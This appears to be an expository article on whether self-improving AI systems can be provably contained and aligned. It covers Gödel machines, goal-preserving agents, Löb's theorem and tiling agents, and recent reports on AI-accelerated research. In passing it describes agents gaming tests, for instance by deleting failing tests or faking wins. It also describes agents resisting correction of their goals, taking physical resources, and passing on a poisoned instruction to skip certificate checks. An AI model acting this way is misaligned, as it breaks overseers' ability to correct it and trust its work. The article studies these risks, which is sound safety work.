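# Provable containment and alignment of AI systems that keep improving their own learning

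## What a guarantee about a self-improving learner would have to say

A self-improving AI system uses its own experience to make lasting changes to itself. The change may be as small as a new line in the instructions it reads before each task, or it may alter how the system learns. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Parts of the idea now exist as working software built on large language models.

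The safety problem arises because the learner's changes to itself last. A developer can test today's system, but after a thousand changes it will be a different system, partly produced by its earlier versions. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a system will stay within set limits and keep to its intended aims, and much of the difficulty is in stating what the guarantee would be.

### What changes when an agent improves itself

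A coding agent is a program that receives a bug report, edits source files, runs tests and submits a patch. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a pair made up of a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large neural network whose numerical weights are set by training. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that turn the model's text into actions. The pair excludes the agent's working memory for a single job, because that memory disappears when the job ends. An update is any accepted change to the weights, the scaffold or the learning procedure, and the successor is the system that exists after an update.

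In the simplest case, the agent learns a task. Its developers collect its attempts and corrected solutions, then train the model on them. This changes the model's weights but not the training method the developers wrote.

The agent may also edit its own prompts and tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It identifies the habit, drafts an instruction to run the tests before submitting, tries the instruction on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it. This is self-modification, because the agent's own actions rewrite part of the agent. The change makes the agent better at its job but does not alter how it learns new skills.

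In learning to learn, or meta-learning, a system improves how it learns as well as the skills it acquires. The coding agent does this when it changes the rule for selecting past attempts to train on, so that more of the selected attempts show a missed test and its correction. This changes the data used in every later round of training.

Finally, the agent can edit the procedure that proposes such edits. In the example of Pu and colleagues, the old procedure adjusted the selection rule directly from failure counts. The agent replaces it with a search over several candidate rules and uses that search from then on. Pu and colleagues write *h* for the agent's policy (what it does), *B* for its inductive bias (how it learns) and *U* for the function that revises *B*. Ordinary training changes *h* and standard meta-learning changes *B*, but both leave *U* fixed. They reserve "recursive self-improvement"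 for systems that also revise *U* and reuse the revised version.

Most people use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any process in which each AI system helps produce a better successor, even if humans still do much of the work. AP's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. A company's statement that it has or has not reached recursive self-improvement therefore means little without its definition.

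At every level, a procedure called the gate decides which proposals become updates. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad update and complete if it never rejects a good one. Soundness alone is not enough, because a gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. Real gates usually use a proxy score, a computable measure such as the share of tests passed, in place of the true score, which is what the developers want the system to achieve. In the example above, the agent cannot change the acceptance criteria. Once an agent can edit those too, the soundness of the current gate does not guarantee that later gates will be sound.

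### Systems without an end point

A coding agent with a fixed list of bugs to fix will eventually run out of things to learn. An open-ended system does not. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the property relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be patches, game strategies or aircraft designs. The observer studies the artifacts up to time *t* and predicts the one that will appear at a later time *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

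- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T* there is a still later *T′* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. An observer who stops studying at time *t* always has a less predictable artifact ahead.
- Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. A longer history makes the same artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but the set fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo, the Go program, meets both conditions for human players because studying its games improves their results against it, and further training still produced strategies that beat them. A system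 can also meet the conditions only for a time. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

An open-ended system might be harmless, since the definition doesn't measure danger. But the novelty condition is a problem for anyone who hopes to test a system only once. A test suite reflects what its writers knew when they wrote it. If the system later fails in new ways, the suite will miss them. The learnability condition helps somewhat, because an assessor who keeps studying the system can keep up with it, but only within the limits of the assessor's capacity. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman system's products might remain learnable to the system itself, which has a larger memory, after people can no longer follow them.

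### Containment and alignment

Containment means limiting a system's effects on the outside world to permitted channels. The coding agent, for example, might be allowed only to submit patches to one repository, with no network access. Alignment means that a system pursues what its developers or users intend.

Neither containment nor alignment implies the other. A perfectly sealed agent may learn to write patches that detect the test suite and return the expected answers. Nothing leaves except through the permitted channel, but the user still gets broken software. Conversely, an agent that pursues exactly what its user intends may find a gap in the network block and download a missing library because the job needs it. This breaks containment, and the agent's good intentions offer no protection if an attacker has tampered with the library.

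Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that shows how a fault can spread through a permitted channel. It used Hyperagents, a system in which a meta-agent edits both a task agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks involving self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. A sandbox would not have caught this, because the agent is supposed to deliver code. Since the experimenters planted the cause, the result shows that a fault can spread this way, but not how often that would happen by accident.

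### Five parts of a guarantee

Anyone who offers a guarantee about such a system has to state the property guaranteed, the system covered, the assumptions, and the guarantee's strength and duration. Leaving one out makes the claim sound bigger than it is. The table lists all five for two claims that a vendor of the coding agent might make.

| Part | A modest claim | A lasting guarantee |
|---|---|---|
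| Property | Fixes 480 of 500 held-back bugs | Never writes outside its repository |
| System covered | The present weights and scaffold | Every successor, including those with an edited gate |
| Assumptions | Future bugs resemble the 500 | The operating system enforces file permissions correctly |
| Strength | Evidence | Proof |
| Duration | No further updates | Any number of updates |

A guarantee needs a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove or measure. "Never writes outside its repository" can be made precise far more easily than "never acts against the user's intentions", which is one reason containment looks more provable than alignment.

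Guarantees come in three grades of strength. The strongest is formal verification, a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets its specification. The developer may attach the proof as a certificate that a simple program can check. Next is a probability bound, which allows for failure but limits its chance. The weakest is evidence from tests, which is all that a design like the Darwin Gödel Machine can offer, because it replaces proof with tests. Developers may organise evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. However, a proof applies to the real program only if its assumptions hold there, so a proof about an idealised model can be worth less than good tests of the program itself.

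How long a guarantee holds is a central question for self-improving systems, though ordinary software assurance can mostly ignore it. Pu and colleagues separate claims about one update, about the successors that inherit it, and about a revised improvement mechanism. In the work they survey, evaluations of revised mechanisms focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive and human intervention still works.

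### How small risks add up

Suppose each update the gate accepts has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance of at least one bad update in *n* is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 9.5% after 100 updates, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 updates, the developers would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per update.

Assuming that failures are independent simplifies the calculation, but self-improving systems give little reason to expect independence. If each update has a 0.1% chance of failure and a single blind spot in the gate causes every failure, the failures may all occur together, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 updates could be as low as 0.1%. If no two failures ever occur together, that chance reaches 100%. The assumption that the risk stays constant is more doubtful, because an update that weakens the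 gate raises the risk of every later update.

Even if the risks of separate updates are not independent, the chance of at least one bad update is never more than the sum of those risks. A developer can therefore set a limit on total risk, say 1%, and allot half of it to the first update, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The sum never passes 1%, however long the process runs. But the gate must become stricter with every update. The tenth may carry a risk of only about 1 in 100,000, and the twentieth about 1 in 100 million. Some schedules tighten more slowly, but for an unlimited run the allowed risk must always shrink fast enough to keep the sum small.

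The alternative is an invariant, a property that the original system has and that every accepted update preserves. If both conditions hold, the property passes from each system to its successor for any number of updates, and no risk accumulates. The second condition is the harder one because it has to cover every update that the gate might ever accept, including updates to the gate itself.

### Where self-improvement stands in late 2026

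The leading laboratories publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does, nearly all of them self-reported. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's figure for its Claude models in September. According to AP, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. More recently, Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Claude wrote 90% of September's contributions to the company's code, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and it aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

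On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control. METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this limitation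 and argued that the details could help others go faster.

Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, which is AI-assisted research doubling the baseline pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this determination on what it expects of future models. The company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In the filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had in the past recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. That matters for duration, since a developer who budgets risk per update needs to know how fast the updates are coming.

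In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) doubts that anyone has even a clear framework for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The proposals ranged from fixing computer-security holes to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to people imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, some pictured an AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, and some pictured an AI whose concepts people could not grasp at all. He is not sure how anyone would argue that one of these is more likely than another.

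The gap affects even the decision to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). In Conitzer's simplest model, each of two parties gains 1 by starting, but each start does expected damage *r* to both. At *r* = 1/4, both gain if both start. At *r* = 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting but both would prefer that neither did. At *r* = 3/2, starting harms even the party that starts. Nobody has a sound way to estimate *r*, and Conitzer concludes that while the risks remain this poorly understood, "it is impossible to assert that RSI is safe".

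His evidence is one working group and his own reflection, which shows that informed people disagree but not that a framework is unattainable. Part of his objection also does not apply to a narrow guarantee. A developer can claim that an agent will write only to its own repository for the next 100 updates without forecasting the future of machine intelligence. But the developer must assume that no successor in those 100 updates will find a way out of the sandbox, and that is an assumption about capability, which the updates are meant to increase.

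## The Gödel machine, which changes its code only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the design and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. The proof must cover everything the rewritten program will do, including its own later rewrites. Developers would therefore not have to guess what later versions might be capable of, as long as the axioms they started from were true.

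### From the first program to the first rewrite

The machine runs on a computer for *T* time steps. At step 1, its memory holds a program *p* with two parts. One is a problem solver, such as a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, which may perform quite poorly. The other is a proof searcher that runs alongside the solver. The machine can rewrite both parts.

The programmer also gives the machine a set of axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

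- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next;
- the costs of instructions and the inputs that count as reward;
- the environment, so far as the programmer knows how it responds to the machine's outputs;
- the initial program *p*, including the proof searcher;
- the utility function *u*, which is the goal.

Putting a description of *p* inside *p* is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. The usual utility function is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

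*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *s* is the state of the memory at time *t*, *Env* is the state of the environment and *r* is the reward at each step.

The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or read part of the memory and enter its contents as a fact with a time stamp. None of these instructions can insert an invalid line. The small program also writes a candidate piece of code, *switchprog*, that would rewrite *p*. It succeeds when the proof reaches a "target theorem" of this form, for some time *t*₁ in the near future:

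*u*(run *switchprog* at *t*₁) > *u*(keep running *p* at *t*₁)

The machine then checks that *t*₁ has not passed, waits for it, and hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite all of *p*.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

If the machine kept *p*, the old program would go on searching and might later find a better rewrite, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite it could still find. This leads to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that if the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function the programmer can formalise, starting the proved rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

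The new code is "optimal" only in the sense that it beats what this searcher, on this hardware and in the time left, would otherwise have delivered, as judged by this utility function and these axioms. A better program may exist. The axioms must be consistent, but they can still be wrong about the world. If they understate how often a network connection fails, the machine may prove that a rewrite is an improvement when it actually makes the machine worse. Even with true axioms, the guarantee concerns an average over possible futures, so a rewrite that passes may turn out badly. Schmidhuber allows a worst-case utility function instead, which would suit a containment guarantee better.

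The theorem does not limit the number of rewrites. Since utility counts reward up to the end of the machine's life, a proof that the first rewrite is useful must also account for the later rewrites it leads to. Schmidhuber gives this answer to people who ask what stops a later change from being destructive. However, a single proof then has to cover a great deal, and a machine that tries to prove its successor's proofs reliable faces an obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about itself.

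### A provable rewrite and an unprovable one

Suppose the solver uses a sorting routine that takes 2,000 steps, and the searcher finds a version that takes 1,000 and returns the same output for every input. Installing it takes 50,000 steps, and the machine has 10 billion left. The hardware axioms are enough to prove that the outputs match and that each call saves 1,000 steps, so 50 calls save as many steps as the installation used. The proof must also show that the solver will make at least that many calls and that spare time never lowers the reward. Waiting has no advantage, because the searcher stays in place after the change and can still find whatever it would have found before. In Schmidhuber's similar example, the change doubles the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher, and the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating the exact utility of either choice.

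Now suppose the candidate is a new learning rule that gives more weight to recent data. It gains 10 units of reward if the environment drifts over time and loses 6 if the environment is stable. If *q* is the probability of drift, the expected gain is 10*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 0.375. The machine can prove an expected gain of 2 if an axiom sets *q* at 0.5. If its axioms don't constrain *q*, it can't prove that the rule helps, so it keeps the old one.

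The machine can test the new rule on 1,000 stored examples and record the result as a fact, but that fact covers only those examples. To use it in a proof about future inputs, the machine needs an axiom that connects them to the stored examples, and a person has to choose that axiom. The same is true of most improvements in how a system learns, including the coding agent's better rule for selecting past attempts to train on, because their benefit depends on data that nobody has seen yet.

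The Gödel machine's gate is therefore sound, relative to the axioms, but incomplete. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for programs in general, so some sacrifice is unavoidable. But the Gödel machine's gate blocks many good changes, mainly those that would help it learn to learn.

### Why nobody has built a useful one

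The main obstacle is writing accurate axioms about the world. This is easy for a toy problem. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward, and where a short proof shows that the machine should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. Nobody has axioms that accurate for the users of a piece of software, let alone for the internet. Schmidhuber reasonably argues that if scientists can state an assumption in a paper, a programmer can turn it into an axiom, but the assumption may still be inaccurate.

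Searching for proofs also takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If the language has 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 50²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time this program would need by itself, but here the constant is about 10³⁴. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it has to find the proof for that rewrite with the slow one. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems a programmer should supply at the start to shorten the search. Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, objects in a blog post that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating", since it is the hard part of the problem. Schmidhuber does specify a searcher in full, so the objection applies to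 assuming one that is fast enough to use.

Schmidhuber replies to worries about unprovable improvements by saying that humans can't do much without a proof either. I think history contradicts this, since people, including Schmidhuber himself, have done a lot without proofs.

Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" let a learner modify itself without proof. It periodically checked whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this test. His group's learners used it to solve a task with a far larger state space than most in the literature at the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly tests its changes instead of requiring proof.

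In their survey, Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call the Gödel machine the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. They say early self-improving systems had limited success because they had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models have made this search much smaller. A language model may well propose better rewrites and find proofs faster, but it does not supply true axioms about the world.

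### What the implementation work achieved

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, interviewed Steunebrink, the researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink divided the machine into a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that shares time between them. The Searcher could read and modify all three. To run them he wrote Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own variables and its call stack (the record of which routines are in progress). Sleight divides the work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but Steunebrink reported that it could not crash the virtual machine it ran on.

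He considered self-inspection at any moment a solved problem, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes code, so that a program running on Sleight could reason about them, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. Such provers normally assume that the thing they reason about does not change, but here it includes the running prover. He also doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and leave it alone, and expected that people would have to test and correct a growing system much as they raise a child. In later work, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outlined a different system, Holon, which reasons about the properties of a whole from those of its parts. They require the design to make it possible to tell whether a change preserves a desired property.

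### The goal is an axiom

The Gödel machine's alignment depends on its utility function. The machine cannot replace this function with a bogus one that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the current function. The same rule also protects a mistake in the current function. For example, if the coding agent's utility function measures the share of tests passed, a rewrite that makes the agent delete failing tests may have higher utility, and the machine could correctly prove that it does.

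The design has no separate provision for containment. Schmidhuber suggests, as a strength of the design, that a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. A developer who wanted to forbid this would have to write the prohibition into the utility function or enforce it from outside. The proof requirement has no special protection either. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete its own proof searcher to save time in an environment where endlessly repeating one simple action earns the most reward.

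### Which agents keep their goals

Schmidhuber's machine keeps its utility function because of the way it evaluates a change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when agents in general do the same, to test Omohundro's (2008) argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. In their model, every action affects the world and also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent adds up the utility of future steps, multiplying by another factor of γ, which is below 1, for each step further ahead, so that later steps count for less. The agent's behaviour depends on which of three ways it calculates this sum.

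| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes future actions come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its modified policy | Adopts a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its modified policy | Makes only harmless modifications |

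Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can permanently set its own utility to 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that playing properly earns an average of 0.6 per move, for a total value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent values the hack at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and takes it. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before whether or not it modifies itself, so it values both options at 6 and may choose either. The realistic agent foresees that its hacked successor will no longer care about chess. If that successor would earn 0.1 per move under the original utility function, the hack is worth only about 1, so the agent keeps its utility function unchanged.

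The theorem for realistic agents is proved by induction and holds at every later step. If the present policy is optimal by the original utility function, it will never select a next policy that does worse by that function on anything it may actually encounter. A lasting guarantee needs this kind of invariant, and the theorem doesn't require the utility function to punish self-modification. Hibbard (2012) had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy avoids selecting a worse successor, even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

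The theorem has demanding conditions. The initial policy must be exactly optimal, but a trained neural network could at best be nearly optimal, and the theorem has no version for that case. The agent must know what each self-modification will do. Its utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe next must not depend on which modifications it has made. The result covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might behave badly in others. It also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. A realistic chess agent won't edit its utility function, but it may edit the chess program so that the program reports a win.

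Keeping a goal is also a drawback when the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, although in their formal model only the agent itself can change that function. They see a related problem when designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent then has a reason to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, since any later change is a loss by its current utility function. It may also remove the exploration its designers built in, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected reward.

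## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Before a self-improving agent hands over to a successor, it needs a reason to expect that the successor will do well. It can't get that reason by predicting everything the successor will do, because an agent that could predict a cleverer system's every action would already be as clever. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers did much of the work on this problem, calls this the Vingean principle in *New report* (2015), after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds a size limit, because an agent is part of the world it models and its model has to fit inside that world.

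People already trust machines they can't predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not have listed its moves in advance. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes, they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them a well-founded but abstract belief that it would play to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a system much like oneself. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably in this way about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

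Löb's theorem shows that an agent that acts on proofs, like the Gödel machine, usually can't prove that whatever its successor proves is true. That general belief would be the obvious basis for trusting the successor.

### What the theorem states

Let *T* be a consistent formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so *T* can express facts about its own proofs. Write *T* ⊢ *P* when *T* proves the sentence *P*, and write □*P* for the sentence, inside *T*, that a proof of *P* in *T* exists. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that:

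If *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* itself. If *P* is 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that *T* is consistent. A consistent theory can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof assumes that *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*) and uses a self-referential sentence:

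1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*.
2. Reason inside *T* and suppose □*L*. Then *T* has a proof of *L*, and so of □*L* → *P*. It also has a proof of □*L*, because it can verify any proof it has. Putting these together gives a proof of *P*. So *T* ⊢ (□*L* → □*P*).
3. By the assumption, □*P* implies *P*, so *T* ⊢ (□*L* → *P*).
4. This is equivalent to *L*, so *T* ⊢ *L*, and therefore *T* ⊢ □*L*.
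5. Steps 3 and 4 together give *T* ⊢ *P*.

### Why an agent can't license its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied the theorem to an agent that takes an action *b* only if *T* ⊢ (*b* → *G*), where *G* is its goal. They asked whether such an agent could approve a successor that follows the same rule. A design "tiles" if it approves successors like itself.

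Suppose the coding agent's goal *G* is that no program ever writes outside the repository, and its successor will submit patches for bugs that nobody has reported yet. The agent can prove that □(*b* → *G*) holds for any patch *b* the successor submits. To conclude that the patches are safe, it must also prove that □(*b* → *G*) implies *b* → *G* for every patch the successor might submit. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this implication for a given patch only if it already proves that the patch is safe. *T* can't prove that a harmful patch is safe unless its axioms are false, so it can't prove the implication for all patches.

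The agent can therefore approve a successor that submits only patches the agent has already checked. It can't approve one that acts on every proof in *T*, because it has no proof that such a successor is safe, even if it is. This holds even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, so the obstacle doesn't come from the difficulty of analysing unfamiliar code, which is the subject of Rice's theorem.

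*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the problem to an endless line of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely. Each agent searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that some action earns at least a given utility, trying the highest utilities first. Although all the agents use the same theory, one can fail to trust the next, depending on which utilities the two consider.

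### A chain of weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be PA, and let *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axiom "if *T*ₙ proves *P*, then *P*" for every sentence *P*. An agent that uses *T*₃ can prove that any action a *T*₂ agent takes will serve the goal, because the extra axioms let it infer that an action serves the goal from the fact that *T*₂ proves it does. The *T*₂ agent can approve a *T*₁ agent in the same way, and the *T*₁ agent can approve one that uses PA. The PA agent has no extra axioms, so it can't approve another agent that acts on all proofs in PA.

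A developer who wants 1,000 updates can start with *T*₁₀₀₀. Starting with the union of all these theories doesn't allow an unlimited number. The union proves every *T*ₙ reliable but not itself, so the first agent has to choose a particular *n* for its successor, perhaps a million, and then only *n* more updates are possible. Extending the hierarchy with infinite ordinals still allows only finitely many updates, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

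Each successor also proves fewer theorems than its predecessor. This probably matters little for a coding agent, since proofs about ordinary software rarely need more than PA. The limit on the number of updates matters more for a system meant to keep improving indefinitely.

### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions that avoid the countdown. Herreshoff's "waterfall" uses an endless sequence of theories, each proving the next consistent. Its agents lose no strength, but they are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure someone eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will make sure of this, so it doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

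The other construction, parametric polymorphism, replaces the number *n* with a symbol κ that has no fixed value. An agent assumes that enough levels of trust remain, and its successor works with one level fewer. Since κ could be any number, every generation can follow the same rule. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never learns anything about κ that would force it to stop. But its approval of a successor still depends on an assumption about κ that it can't prove.

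Stronger assumptions can also let a system trust its successor. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if *P* is provable, then *P*" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. Extending the method to "model polymorphism", a related technique for systems that replace themselves, required an infinite hierarchy of these assumptions.

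A more practical option is to leave the proof checker fixed. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the program below it and can be changed while it runs. A person or language model proposing a change must attach a proof that the change is a conservative extension, which adds behaviour without disturbing what already works. The small, trusted core of the proof assistant Lean checks this proof. In Amin's example, the system accepts a change that makes a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

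Even the acceptance criteria can change, but only through the gate one level up. After any number of accepted changes, the interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system never has to prove Lean sound using Lean. People have to trust Lean's core on other grounds. The guarantee covers how programs run, but not what an agent uses them for. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

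A companion program, described in Reservoir's *climber*, makes its theory stronger with each accepted change, whereas the theory in the chain above gets weaker. The proposer submits new axioms with a certificate, written in a separate language, that the axioms are sound. By Gödel's theorem, the growing theory can never include everything the certifying language can prove, as long as that language is consistent. But a developer who is willing to leave the outer checker unchanged may never reach that limit.

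*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that an agent needs no special construction to trust its successor. An agent that uses a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that the logic is sound, so it should accept a proof in that logic from any source. This justifies trusting a successor that uses only the logic. But if the agent also acts on its belief that the logic is sound, it is in effect using a stronger system. A successor that reasons the same way uses the stronger system too, and trusting it requires the further belief that the stronger system is sound.

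### Self-trust in logical induction

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit him with the observation but note that he didn't turn it into a positive result about successors.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. It adjusts prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

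One consequence is a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that the inductor gives a sentence φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. For large *n*, roughly:

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is at least *p*) is at least *p*.

For example, conditional on later giving φ a probability of at least 90%, the inductor already gives φ about 90% or more. Otherwise a trader could buy φ today on that condition and sell it later at a profit. The inductor doesn't have to work out its later results in advance, so this satisfies the Vingean principle. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because a sharp one could fail for self-referential sentences.

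However, the property holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The later reasoner is also the same inductor after more thought, not a successor with a new learning procedure. Finally, the theorem is about beliefs, but an agent also has to choose actions. Soto and Demski tried to add a decision theory in 2023, but Demski and colleagues describe the result as "not a very good one" and say it produced no tiling theorem.

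### Learners that do not act on proofs

Today's AI systems are statistical and act without first requiring a proof. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof-based agents the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor. A critic could reasonably reply that Löb's theorem is a problem with that formal model, since the theorem can't stop a language model from accepting a prompt change that passes its tests.

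But the language model's developers still need a general reason to trust the successor. Suppose the agent accepts the next update because 500 earlier ones passed the tests and worked well. The agent is assuming that the new update resembles the old ones and that its way of judging the record is reliable. If the update changes how the system learns or judges evidence, both assumptions need checking again. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results.

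This is a weaker problem than Löb's. An agent can gather fresh data or ask an independent evaluator to test its judgement, while checking more examples can't remove the logical obstacle for *T*. But such evidence leaves some risk at every update. It is hard to see how ordinary tests could establish the ever smaller risks that an unlimited run requires, so proofs remain attractive.

### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

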